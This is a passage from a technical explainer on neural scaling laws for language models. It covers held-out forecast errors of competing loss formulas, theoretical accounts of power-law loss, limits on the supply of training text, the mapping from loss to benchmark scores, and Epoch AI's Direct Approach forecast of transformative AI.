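Because the Chinchilla law leaves out the interaction, its residuals form a saddle across the Farseer grid. They are small in the middle and grow to several per cent towards the corners, with opposite signs in different corners. This is the two-dimensional version of the bowed residuals left by fitting a straight line to a curve. The new formula was more accurate than the Chinchilla law on 76 per cent of the runs.

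To test the forecasts, the team held out the largest models, the largest token counts, and a few runs beyond both. For Meta's grid, three runs were beyond both, each with 5.8 to 10.8 billion parameters and about 10^22 operations, roughly ten times the compute of the largest run in the grid. The team also repeated every fit on a sparse, L-shaped selection of low-compute runs, which pairs the smallest models with many token counts and the smallest token counts with many model sizes. The results below are for Meta's grid. R-squared is calculated on held-out runs inside the fitted range, and errors are mean absolute percentage errors (MAPE).

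| Formula | Runs in the fit | R-squared | Error inside the range | Error on the far runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | full grid | 0.992 | 0.81% | 5.17% |
| Farseer | full grid | 0.967 | 1.66% | 3.98% |
| Skaling | full grid | 0.998 | 0.33% | 0.70% |
| Chinchilla | sparse grid | 0.955 | 2.19% | 14.63% |
| Farseer | sparse grid | 0.987 | 0.82% | 4.64% |
| Skaling | sparse grid | 0.998 | 0.33% | 1.15% |

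A Chinchilla fit with an R-squared of 0.992 had an average error of 5.2 per cent on the larger test runs. Under the refitted Chinchilla constants, an error of that size at 10^22 operations corresponds to a five- to tenfold difference in compute, depending on its direction, which is about as far as the forecast had to extrapolate. A higher R-squared did not always mean a smaller forecast error. On the full grid, the Farseer formula had a lower R-squared than the Chinchilla law but a smaller error on the larger runs. On the Farseer sweep's own data, the Farseer formula had a higher R-squared when fitted to the full grid than to the sparse one (0.998 against 0.995), but a larger error on the larger runs (2.3 per cent against 1.5).

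The Meta team leaves R-squared out of the three columns that measure extrapolation in this comparison. The test sets for those columns contain few runs from a narrow part of the grid, so their losses are close together. R-squared is then as unreliable as in the earlier example, where a good forecast scored −0.54.

They do report R-squared in a further test, which holds out the eight runs that used the most compute at each of 14 ratios of tokens to parameters. Near the compute-optimal ratio, the Chinchilla law's R-squared fell to 0.47, with an average error of 3.5 per cent. That R-squared looks very poor but the error looks small, and a reader would need to convert the error into compute to see that it matters. A simpler method, which fits a separate power law with a floor to loss against compute at each ratio, gave the best forecasts at those ratios. Its average error was 0.77 per cent, against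 0.88 for the new formula. This may help explain Marin's results, since predicting the next larger run under one fixed recipe is much easier than predicting the whole loss surface.

The new formula did no better than the additive law on the original Chinchilla runs, where the interaction was weak. Its floor also trades off against k. On the Farseer runs the fitted floor dropped to 0.03, compared with 0.45 for the Chinchilla law, and the Meta team does not believe that the true floor is near zero. None of the team's runs is large enough to show where the loss levels off, so in much longer forecasts, formulas that fit the existing runs almost equally well can still predict different losses. The Farseer team also found that the best number of tokens per parameter rises with the compute budget, whereas *Skaling* reports that it falls on largely the same runs and rises on Meta's own.

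### Which forecasts become public

Teams choose which forecasts to publish, and a company has little reason to announce one that failed. This matters a great deal when the evidence is a few accurate forecasts. Suppose ten teams each forecast one large run, with errors that have a standard deviation of 3 per cent, and only the most accurate team publishes. Its error will typically be about 0.25 per cent, close to Delphi's. Registering forecasts protects against this only if readers can find all of them, including the ones that failed.

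Marin comes closer to this than most developers, since it posts its plans, predictions and loss curves publicly during the work. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* lists many null results, including three data changes marked "No major improvement compared to control." However, the list is partly hand-curated, and one entry, on using scaling laws to predict an earlier model, has no conclusion listed. A table of every forecast the project has registered, with the date, predicted loss, final loss and any changes made during the run, would be more convincing than any single figure.

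Papers that propose a formula are subject to a similar bias. The Farseer team reported an average error of 0.50 per cent over its extrapolation targets. When the Meta team fitted the same formula to a smaller part of the same sweep, its error on the far runs was 2.43 per cent. The Meta team tried several search programs, including the Farseer team's own, but could not reduce the error much. The two figures could both be correct, since the Meta team's test held out more runs and the formula is hard to fit. But each team got its best results from its own formula, so a comparison by a third group, with the test runs hidden from everyone, would be more conclusive.

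The forecasting record also depends on which models developers choose to train. Dial explains that the Marin team wanted an architecture it could trust to scale predictably, partly because it registers forecasts, and that a design far from its earlier ones would have needed larger benefits to justify the risk. In the month before launch, the team looked for faults and found a numerical error that affected roughly one run in ten. It also found an embedding setting that looked fine until a 20 per cent higher learning rate produced growing spikes in the gradients. An earlier Marin model with 32 billion parameters had no such preparation, and according to Hall, its loss spiked repeatedly and the team had to alter the network during the run. A curve fitted to healthy small runs contains no information about failures of this kind, so the published forecast errors describe runs that went well, by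 developers who had worked hard to make them predictable.

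## Theories of why loss follows a power law

Several formulas can fit the same small runs almost equally well but predict different losses at larger scales. A theory could decide between them if it determined the curve's shape or constants without using the measured losses. Researchers have proposed many explanations for the power law. Most predict the general shape, and a few also predict the exponent.

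### Patterns whose frequencies follow a power law

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a language model learns many separate facts and skills, which they call quanta. Continuing a numbered list is one example. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and learns the most frequently useful ones first. Their central assumption is that the kth quantum in this order helps with a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(α+1).

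The derivation is short. Suppose that the average loss on tokens that need a quantum is b before the model learns it and a afterwards. A model that has learned the first n quanta then has the loss

L = a + (b − a) × (share of tokens that need a quantum beyond the nth).

That share is the sum of the frequencies after the nth. The sum is roughly the integral of k^−(α+1) from n to infinity, which is proportional to n^−α, so the loss is a power law in n with a floor at a.

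Two further assumptions turn n into tokens and parameters. If a model learns a quantum after seeing a fixed number of examples of it, the last quantum learned from D tokens satisfies n^(α+1) ∝ D, and the loss above the floor falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the loss above the floor falls as N^−α. The theory therefore links the two exponents, and anyone with a published sweep can check the link. This table does so for four sets of published exponents:

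| Runs | Parameter exponent | Data exponent the theory implies | Data exponent fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's sweep | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Chinchilla runs, refitted constants | 0.348 | 0.258 | 0.366 |
| Barkeshli's two-layer models, standard set-up | 0.354 | 0.261 | 0.511 |
| Barkeshli's two-layer models, settings scaled to model width | 0.501 | 0.334 | 0.408 |

The fitted data exponent is larger than predicted in every case, and for the Chinchilla runs the gap is about five times its standard error. The mismatch is evidence mainly against the two further assumptions, which Michaud and colleagues offer as one possible mechanism. Even so, forecasters can't yet get the data exponent from the theory.

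Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial task built to satisfy it. The task has 500 subtasks, whose frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4. In each subtask, a small network must determine whether three particular bits of a 100-bit string contain an odd or even number of ones. The network's loss on each subtask dropped abruptly once it had enough data, while its average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly, roughly along the predicted curve. So the mechanism can produce a power law when the data have the structure the theory assumes.

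Establishing whether ordinary text has that structure is harder. Michaud and colleagues measured a parameter exponent of 0.083 on the Pythia models, which implies that the frequencies of the quanta fall with a slope of −1.083 on log-log axes. To estimate the frequencies directly, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those that would adjust the model's parameters in similar directions during training. The group sizes fell with a slope of −1.24, with an estimated uncertainty of 0.2 or more.

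This is weak support. Slopes between −1.04 and −1.44 allow any parameter exponent from 0.04 to 0.44, a range that includes both Kaplan's value and Chinchilla's very different one. The exponent of 0.083 also comes from a fit that omits the theory's loss floor and excludes the largest of the seven models, which broke the trend. Michaud and colleagues consider their riskiest assumption to be, probably, that everything a model learns is discrete. The stepwise token learning that Wang's team later saw in a single run fits that assumption, but the Pythia models' loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes, not just one.

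### Exponents predicted from the text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the data exponent from two measurements, without fitting a curve of loss against tokens. They argue that words far back in a passage help only slightly to predict the next one, and that a model needs a lot of text to tell a slight influence from chance. Training on more text therefore lets the model use more of the passage.

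The first measurement is the entropy exponent, γ. Let H(n) be the lowest average loss possible for a predictor that sees only the previous n tokens. H(n) falls towards a limit, H∞, as n grows, and the theory assumes that the gap between them shrinks as n^−γ. The second measurement is the correlation exponent, β, which describes how fast the statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, as n^−β.

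In a sample of D tokens, chance alone produces apparent links of about 1/√D. A real link at distance n stands out only if n^−β is larger than that, so the model can use tokens up to a distance of about D^(1/(2β)). Putting this distance into the entropy formula gives

L − H∞ ∝ D^(−γ/(2β)).

This β is a property of the text, unlike the β in the Chinchilla law, which corresponds to the ratio γ/(2β).

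Cagnetta and colleagues tested the prediction on TinyStories and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The number of possible passages grows exponentially with length, so they couldn't measure H(n) by counting. Instead, they estimated it from the losses of their best-trained models at each n. For the test, they trained a separate model at each token count, checked that larger models did no better, and kept the lowest loss over several maximum passage lengths.

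| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.172 to 0.198 | 0.116 to 0.166 |
| Measured, five smallest token counts | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured, all token counts used (12 and 8) | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

The agreement is impressive for a formula with no free parameters, and it is a much harder test than fitting a curve and reporting R-squared. But the measured exponent for TinyStories drifts downwards as larger runs enter the fit, and at 12 points its interval barely overlaps the predicted one. These log-log fits don't include a loss floor, which would cause such a drift if the loss has one. The estimates of γ seem to have the same flaw. If so, both numbers would be too small by a similar factor, so they could agree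 while understating the exponent of the reducible loss.

The derivation also assumes that a model quickly learns to use the tokens within its reach. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this by fitting a power law with a floor to the loss at each short distance, choosing each floor to maximise R-squared. As in the earlier example, a floor set too high barely lowers R-squared but makes the loss appear to fall faster, which would favour their assumption. When they rescaled the loss curves for different distances so that they should coincide, the curves of the Llama-style models lined up best with β at about 0.65. That value would give a data exponent of 0.25, but the measured exponent of those models remained compatible with 0.185.

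Even at the largest training token counts, the models could use only a few tens of previous tokens, and Cagnetta and colleagues say it is an open question whether the theory holds for trillions of training tokens. In WikiText, the correlations follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and a different one beyond. The theory implies that the data exponent should change once the model can use tokens beyond that distance. If so, a single exponent fitted to small runs would be wrong for large ones, even if it fitted the small runs well.

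### Power-law loss from data without a power law

Barkeshli and colleagues asked whether the data need to contain a power law for loss to follow one. They generated a random graph of 8,192 nodes joined by about 53,000 links, and trained small language models to predict walks on it. Each node serves as a token, and each step goes to a randomly chosen neighbour. No node is much more common than the others, and correlations along the walk decay exponentially. These data lack the structure that the quanta and distance accounts rely on, since only the current node helps to predict the next.

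The loss still followed a power law with a floor. The table shows the average squared error of that formula and of an exponential with a floor, both fitted to loss against tokens for models of fixed size.

| Training data | Power law in the data? | Data exponent | Error, power law | Error, exponential | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks on the random graph | no | 0.75 | 8.9 × 10^−8 | 2.1 × 10^−6 | 24 |
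| Same graph, uneven step probabilities | no | 0.74 | 5.2 × 10^−8 | 2.1 × 10^−6 | 41 |
| Walks on a graph with a few very well-connected nodes | yes | 0.74 | 1.3 × 10^−8 | 5.1 × 10^−7 | 38 |
| Token pairs sampled from web text statistics | yes | 0.55 | 1.7 × 10^−7 | 6.5 × 10^−5 | 392 |
| Web text | yes | 0.41 | 9.1 × 10^−5 | 1.3 × 10^−3 | 15 |

The errors are hard to compare between rows because the range of losses differs. The power law's advantage over the exponential, measured by the ratios, was larger on the random walks than on real text. Someone who saw only the loss curves could not tell which data contained a power law.

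We can expect some power law even here, because a program that learned the graph by counting how often each step occurs would have an excess loss proportional to 1/D from sampling error alone. For this graph, the formula of Barkeshli and colleagues gives about 49,000/D nats, or 0.005 nats at ten million tokens. The trained models improved more slowly, with an exponent of 0.75, and this counting argument doesn't explain that exponent. On a larger graph, with 50,000 nodes and two million links, the exponent averaged 1.36.

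The power law on random graphs appeared only after a careful search over learning rates. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that an ideal search over training methods might remove the power law in model size, since small models often fail to learn things they could represent. They also suggest that power laws may develop inside the network during training even when the data have none, in which case a version of the feature-based theories could still be correct.

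Other theories derive similar curves from different assumptions. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) derives a power law from an exponential distribution of the barriers that a network must cross as it learns. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu attributes part of the loss to interference, which arises because a model has to represent many more features than its width has room for. This part of the loss is inversely proportional to the width. A post titled *neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* uses percolation theory, the physics of how clusters connect, to combine the quanta idea with an older one in which the network approximates a smooth function on data with few underlying dimensions.

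Many mechanisms can produce a power law, so a good power-law fit does not identify which one is responsible. Evidence for a mechanism has to come from a prediction that its rivals don't share. One such prediction is the relation between the parameter and data exponents, which the simplest form of the quanta theory gets wrong. Another is an exponent calculated from text statistics, which has so far matched the measured exponent in small-scale tests.

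### Splitting the loss into three parts

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, argue that only one component of the loss follows a power law. They start from the rank of the correct token, which is the number of other tokens to which the model gave a higher probability. Grouping tokens by this rank lets them rewrite the loss exactly as

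cross-entropy = error-entropy + self-alignment − confidence.

Error-entropy is the entropy of the correct tokens' ranks. It is low when the correct token nearly always has the same rank, for example when it is almost always the model's top choice. The other two parts use the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct tokens at each rank. Confidence is the logarithm of the sum of these means. Self-alignment measures how far the means, rescaled to add up to one, differ from the actual shares of tokens at each rank.

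To split the loss this way in the four-token example from the start, suppose that the correct tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 were the model's top choices and those with 0.1 and 0.25 were its second choices. Half the tokens are at each rank, so the error-entropy is 0.693 nats. The typical probabilities at the two ranks are 0.632 and 0.158, which add up to 0.791, so the confidence is −0.235. Rescaled to sum to 1, they are 0.8 and 0.2, which gives a self-alignment of 0.223. Subtracting the confidence from the sum of the other two parts gives 0.693 + 0.223 + 0.235 = 1.15 nats, the same loss as before.

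Yan and colleagues calculated the parts for 32 public models with up to 70 billion parameters and fitted each against model size with a log-log line and no floor. The R-squared values over all the models were:

| Test text | Whole loss | Error-entropy | Self-alignment | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.842 | 0.863 | 0.355 | 0.020 |
| C4 (web text) | 0.870 | 0.901 | 0.219 | 0.049 |
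| Computer code | 0.674 | 0.723 | 0.323 | 0.020 |

Error-entropy makes up 80 to 90 per cent of the loss in small models, and its share shrinks as models grow. Yan and colleagues conclude that this is why the cross-entropy law looks accurate for small models but fails for very large ones.

The split is exact, but the conclusion is too strong. Error-entropy fits a power law only slightly better than the whole loss does, and within the Pythia and GPT-2 families it fits slightly worse on C4. The 32 models come from different developers, who used different tokenizers and amounts of text, so their losses per token aren't strictly comparable and the models differ in more than size. The reported failure is also that of a power law without a floor, and a loss with a floor always bends away from a straight log-log line. OpenAI's curve for GPT-4 included a floor, and Delphi's forecast was accurate to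 within 0.2 per cent over a 300-fold increase in compute. These results show that forecasts can remain accurate well beyond the fitted runs, though they don't rule out a breakdown at still larger sizes. When Yan and colleagues added a Llama model with 405 billion parameters to their charts, the whole loss still scaled clearly.

Error-entropy also cannot follow a power law with no floor forever. If one token always has a 60 per cent chance of coming next and one other has 40 per cent, a perfect model would rank the correct token first 60 per cent of the time, so its error-entropy would be 0.673 nats. Its self-alignment and confidence would both be zero, so the floor of the loss would consist entirely of error-entropy.

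### Where a log-linear line must end

Theory gives the clearest guidance on the floor. Cross-entropy cannot fall below the entropy of the text, which is above zero whenever the next token is partly a matter of chance. The floor appears as the constant a in the quanta theory, as H∞ in the distance theory, and as the entropy of the steps on the graph in the counting argument. This favours formulas with a floor, but it doesn't give the floor's value. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that natural language has no true generating model from which to calculate an entropy. They estimate the entropy from the floors of their own fits, which gives 3.18 nats for web text, while the refitted Chinchilla floor is 1.82. The text and tokenizers differ, and Barkeshli and colleagues' models saw at most 100 tokens at a time, so the floor partly reflects how much text a model can see.

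A log-linear loss curve does have a theoretical basis, in a very simple case. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, analyse a model that predicts the next token from the current one alone, using squared error instead of cross-entropy. They assume that the kth most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/k, a pattern known as Zipf's law, which real word frequencies roughly follow. With plain gradient descent and a vocabulary of d tokens, the number of training steps t needed to cut the excess loss to a fraction ε of its starting value is about d^(1−ε). Rearranging gives

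ε ≈ 1 − log(t) / log(d),

which is a straight line against the logarithm of the steps. With 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, each tenfold increase in steps removes about 22 per cent of the starting excess, and the line reaches zero at around 32,000 steps. By then the model has learned even the rarest tokens, and there is nothing left for the line to remove.

The straight line is a borderline case. If frequencies fall faster than 1/k, as 1/k^s with s above 1, the excess loss falls as a power of the steps with exponent (s − 1)/s. This is the quanta theory's data exponent with s = α + 1. Under sign descent, a simplified version of the Adam optimiser that most language models use, the straight line appears when frequencies fall as 1/√k instead. The result concerns repeated steps on fixed data, so it is not evidence that real models have log-linear curves against training tokens. It shows that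 a list of patterns can give a log-linear curve, which ends when the patterns run out.

For real text, the floor limits how far any log-linear line can hold. With a floor of 1.82 nats, the invented line from the first section falls below the floor at about 9 × 10^14 tokens, around a millionth of the token count at which it reaches zero. The line must fail by that point, but a smooth curve that approaches the floor leaves the line well before then, and how early depends on the exponent.

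## From a loss curve to forecasts of future models

A curve with the right shape and an accurate floor still predicts only the loss of a model with a given size and token count. Forecasting what later AI systems will be able to do also requires assuming that developers will have enough text, that they will train new models in much the same way as the models used to fit the curve, and that a lower loss will mean better performance on useful tasks.

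### The supply of new text

The Chinchilla law assumes that every training token is new. When a developer runs short of text and repeats some of it, the number of tokens processed, T, exceeds the number of unique tokens, D, but the law still assumes that repeated text lowers the loss as much as new text would. The law also cannot represent overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting other text.

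The formula in *Practical Scaling Laws* separates the two counts:

L = E + (L0 − E) × h / (1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c N^γ / D^δ.

L0 is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, which is 10.37 nats for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The quantity h adds up the effects of too small a model, too little training, and too little unique text for the model's size. When h is small and unique text is plentiful, the formula reduces to the Chinchilla law. When h is large, the loss approaches L0 instead of growing without limit.

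The last term in h rises with model size, so a fixed collection of text has a best model size, and larger models do worse however long they train. Minimising the sum of the first and last terms gives N^(α+γ) = (αa / γc) × D^δ. With the paper's illustrative constants (α = 0.34, γ = 0.5 and δ = 1), ten times more unique text supports a model about 15 times larger. The formula predicts the lowest validation loss a run reaches, so it assumes the developer stops training before overfitting sets in. For Dwyer's runs, that would be the low point of 2.80.

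The paper tested the formula on Muennighoff's runs, the only public language-model sweep in its comparison that repeats text. It fitted each formula to the runs that used less compute, then predicted the loss of the tenth that used the most. The new formula's typical error was about 6 per cent of the loss, against 8 per cent for Muennighoff's formula and 9 per cent for the Chinchilla law. The new formula had the lowest error in 16 of 18 such tests. One of the two exceptions was a set of TinyStories runs, where its error was 18 per cent, against 8 per cent for Muennighoff's formula. Its error was less than 1 per cent on the Chinchilla and Farseer sweeps, which don't repeat text, but 6 per cent on Porian's runs, which don't either, so repetition isn't the only thing that makes a sweep hard to extrapolate.

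Kim, Kotha and colleagues, in *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute*, studied the extreme case, where text is fixed and compute is free. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text. With the standard recipe, more passes over the text eventually raised the validation loss, and so did larger models: one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the number of passes tuned for each. The remedy was weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters a little at every step, at up to 30 times its usual strength. The loss then fell steadily with model size:

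L = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02, with N in billions of parameters.

Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered the loss further. The team estimates that an unlimited number of models of unlimited size would reach a loss of 3.17, compared with 3.75 for the standard recipe, which would need 5.17 times more text to match it. Both limits are fitted floors, and the earlier simulations showed that a few runs determine a floor poorly. The equation above has three constants fitted to four model sizes, and 3.17 is the floor of a curve fitted to other estimated floors. But much of the gain does not depend on extrapolation, because an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models that the team trained already improved the loss as much as 3.75 times more text would.

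Developers may need such methods soon. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by 3 per cent a year while the compute spent on pretraining grows fourfold each year. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens (plausible range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). Marin's largest model was trained on 18 trillion. The Chinchilla advice is to use about twice as much text when compute quadruples, so four more years of fourfold growth in compute would take 18 trillion tokens to 288 trillion.

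It is hard to tell from the fitted curves how much a shortage of training text would matter. Under the refitted Chinchilla constants, text beyond 300 trillion tokens could lower the loss by only about 0.01 nats. This is a third of the standard error of the loss floor, so the fit can't distinguish it from zero or from several times as much. A shortage would also matter more if the benefit of text grows with model size, as in the Farseer sweep.

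### Changes to the training recipe

Fitted constants hold for one network design, optimiser, learning-rate schedule and mix of text. *Practical Scaling Laws* advises refitting them whenever any of these changes, and developers will probably have changed them all by the date of a long-range forecast. Forecasters usually account for this by treating a better training recipe as a multiplier on compute or text. If a new recipe needs half the tokens to reach a given loss, they count each of its tokens as two.

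This conversion is exact only if both recipes have the same exponent β and loss floor E. If the old recipe's loss is E + A_old/D^β and the new one's is E + A_new/D^β, the old recipe needs (A_old/A_new)^(1/β) times as many tokens to reach the same loss at any scale. If the exponents or floors differ, the multiple changes with scale, so a gain measured on small models may shrink or grow on large ones.

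Kim and colleagues could check this for their own recipes. Across four token counts of up to 1.6 billion, the fitted exponents were all 0.23 or 0.24 and the fitted floors were between 1.89 and 1.96 nats. They argue that the true floors should be equal, because any recipe that learns perfectly from unlimited data would reach a loss equal to the entropy of the text. That is reasonable, but the data can't confirm it. The fitted floors differ by up to 0.07 nats, which is more than Chinchilla's loss would have fallen with 14 times the compute.

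A change in the text is harder to handle because it also changes the floor. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) relates the losses of models trained on two different datasets by a shifted power law: the reducible loss on one is proportional to a power of the reducible loss on the other. The relation held even between all-code datasets and datasets with no code, and it sometimes predicted better than extending a single dataset's own curve. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) applies a similar power law to different kinds of test text, using 255 models trained on three collections. It separates a model's initial disadvantage on one kind of text from the rate at which scaling reduces it, a distinction that is lost in an average loss. Both methods need runs on the text in question, so neither can yet be applied to the data mix of 2029.

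The mix matters because a developer can change it so that a model learns a particular skill earlier. A model trained on general web text has to process a great deal of unrelated material before it sees enough advanced mathematics to learn much of it. A smaller model can learn the same mathematics from a collection that contains more of it, and a curve fitted to the old mix would not predict this. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, analysed 92 open models to explain why smaller ones trained on curated data, or with a different design, sometimes beat larger ones trained on more tokens. The loss can also mislead in the other direction, because a mix with more code, like Snowball's, gives a lower average loss even if the model has become no better at anything else.

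### From loss to test scores

Even a perfect loss forecast would leave open what the model can do. In the simplest case, a test score y follows a smooth function of the perplexity x on some validation text, such as

y = a e^(cx) + b.

A forecaster could then fit a, b and c on small models and predict the score of a large one. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often this works. They sorted the 46 tasks on which Gadre's team had tested its models by how score varied with loss. Only 18 tasks (39 per cent) improved smoothly and predictably. In the other 28, which included well-known tests, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, were too noisy to extrapolate, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped.

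The result also depends on the validation text. Models trained on different collections need a common text for comparison, and Lourie and colleagues show that the choice of text can reverse the ranking. When they compared two training collections on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, one looked better if they measured perplexity on web text and the other if they measured it on computer code.

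They then compared ten tasks that appeared both in Gadre's study and in a later one. To put the two studies on the same scale, they measured perplexity on the C4 web collection for 200 checkpoints from the later study. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, followed a clean curve in the later study but rose and fell in Gadre's, which offered fewer answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the later study, apparently because the models' losses were too close together. The trend was visible in Gadre's study, where the models covered a wider range of losses.

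The figure of 39 per cent is probably too pessimistic for larger models. Gadre's largest model had 6.9 billion parameters and many were far smaller, so much of the data on hard tasks comes from models that perform close to chance. A task that shows no trend at these sizes may well show one in larger models. But this doesn't help someone forecasting from small runs, who has only the small models' results to work with.

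*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) forecasts test accuracy directly from the training budget. From 130 runs at Apple, the researchers found that the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests follows a simple power law in the training budget, as long as the number of tokens per parameter stays fixed. Their fit extrapolated better than forecasting the loss first and then predicting accuracy from it.

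For Delphi, Marin used loss as an intermediate step in forecasting scores on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), HumanEval (short programming problems) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Its two-step regression combined a scaling law based on compute with an observational one, fitted to existing models instead of a controlled sweep. The well-known error of 0.2 per cent applies to Delphi's loss, not to these scores.

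### The best scores that a budget has bought

Most people use models that have had post-training, which is further training after pretraining that teaches them to follow instructions or solve problems. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore leave out the loss and ask what score a model can reach with a given pretraining budget. They used about 5,000 existing evaluations of open models and ran about 2,400 more, on models released up to March 2026.

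Their curve estimates the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute. The fit weights a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, which raises the curve until about 2 per cent of models lie above it. The curve is S-shaped in the logarithm of compute, so it can level off below a perfect score. The table gives its height at 10^24 operations, a little under twice the compute used to train Chinchilla.

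| Test | What it contains | Attainable score | Did the curve hold for newer models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% | Less well in the earliest comparison |
| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 70% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Hard exam questions | 56% | Yes |
| MATH, level 5 | The hardest competition problems | 54% | No, scores kept rising |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% | Yes |
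| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 42% | Yes |

To test stability, they divided the leaderboard models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and checked it on the next. On the four tests marked "yes", the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98 per cent. That margin is looser than it sounds, because at 96 per cent twice as many models beat the curve as expected. Over all six tests, a flat line that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve. Each test also covers only neighbouring periods and excludes compute levels beyond those in the fit, so it is much easier than forecasting several years ahead.

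Such a curve can go out of date quickly in mathematics. In a separate fit that uses model size and release date, the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3 to 94 per cent between the start and end of the data. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on stored knowledge, it rose from 15 to 52 per cent. A model of that size would need about 13 trillion training tokens to use 10^24 operations. Many such models used less, so the table's 54 per cent for MATH was already far too low for recent ones.

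Reinforcement learning is a likely cause. In this form of post-training, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Zhang and colleagues do not separate it from other kinds of post-training. However, they found that pretrained models scored far below the attainable curve on mathematics and instruction-following but close to it on MMLU-Pro, as one would expect if post-training brings out skills more than it adds facts. None of these gains appear on a pretraining loss curve. Its horizontal axis leaves out the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and its vertical axis measures how well the model predicts ordinary text, which reinforcement learning does not aim to improve. No published scaling law for reinforcement learning is nearly as well established as the Chinchilla law.

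### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed a way to get from a loss curve to human-level ability without any test scores. Their method, which they call the Direct Approach, rests on the assumption that a model whose work an expert cannot tell from a skilled person's must be at least as competent as that person. It has five steps:

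1. Split the loss into the entropy of the text and the excess above it. If the fitted floor equals the entropy, the excess is the reducible loss, R. It also measures how easily an ideal judge can tell the model's text from real text.
2. Work out how much text that judge needs. Each token shifts the judge's log-odds by R nats on average. Starting from even odds, reaching 90 per cent confidence takes about 1.76/R tokens.
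3. Multiply by a slowdown factor, because people notice less than an ideal judge does.
4. Choose how long the model must go undetected. For scientific research, the length of a paper is a natural guide.
5. Use the Chinchilla law to find the compute at which R is small enough.

With the refitted constants, Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 0.16 nats, so an ideal judge would need about 11 tokens to tell its text from human text. Epoch AI, which turned the method into an interactive forecast, used a median slowdown of 53 for human judges, so a person would need about 590 tokens, or roughly a page. Epoch's range for the required length runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a geometric midpoint of about 21,000. For a person to need 21,000 tokens, a model's reducible loss would have to be 0.0044 nats, a seventh of the standard error of the Chinchilla floor.

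The last step is very sensitive to the fitted constants. Reaching 0.0044 nats takes about 10^35 operations with the constants Hoffmann's team published and about 3 × 10^32 with the refitted ones, a difference of a factor of about 400 between two fits to largely the same runs. Ten times more compute lengthens the text a judge needs by only 40 to 50 per cent.

Epoch AI combined the compute requirement with projections of spending, hardware and algorithmic progress, treating algorithmic progress as a multiplier on compute. It also shifted the requirement to reflect that runs of about 10^25 operations had not produced transformative AI, meaning AI with effects comparable to those of the industrial revolution. This gave a 57 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85 per cent by 2050, with a median of 2029. Epoch AI said that these figures were not its overall view.

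Epoch AI's dated list of changes shows how much judgment went into its forecasts. In July 2023, Epoch AI replaced an internal poll on algorithmic progress with an estimate from computer vision. In August, it fixed a bug that had produced extremely low compute requirements in a small share of simulations. In October, it revised its estimates of algorithmic progress and of growth in spending, which it had based only on the largest training runs. In January 2024, it stopped scaling the probabilities to add up to 1 within this century, because doing so assumed that transformative AI would certainly arrive by 2100.

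In 2024 the research group Convergence Analysis varied the slowdown factor and the required length, and found that plausible changes could make the median forecast date a few decades later. Changes in the other direction had little effect, because the forecast was already conditional on transformative AI not having arrived. The group also reran an earlier version of the calculation with Besiroglu's corrected constants, which made the forecast dates earlier. Putting the five outlying Chinchilla runs back into the fit made them much earlier still.

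In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere liked the method but questioned several steps. A constant slowdown in judges' updating is doubtful, because judges who know they update too slowly could correct for it. An average over tokens also poorly describes a model that writes almost perfectly but occasionally reveals that it is a machine. The mathematics treats language as a process with fixed statistics, which may not suit papers that report new discoveries. A related weakness is that the forecast applies the Chinchilla constants, which describe web text, to scientific writing.

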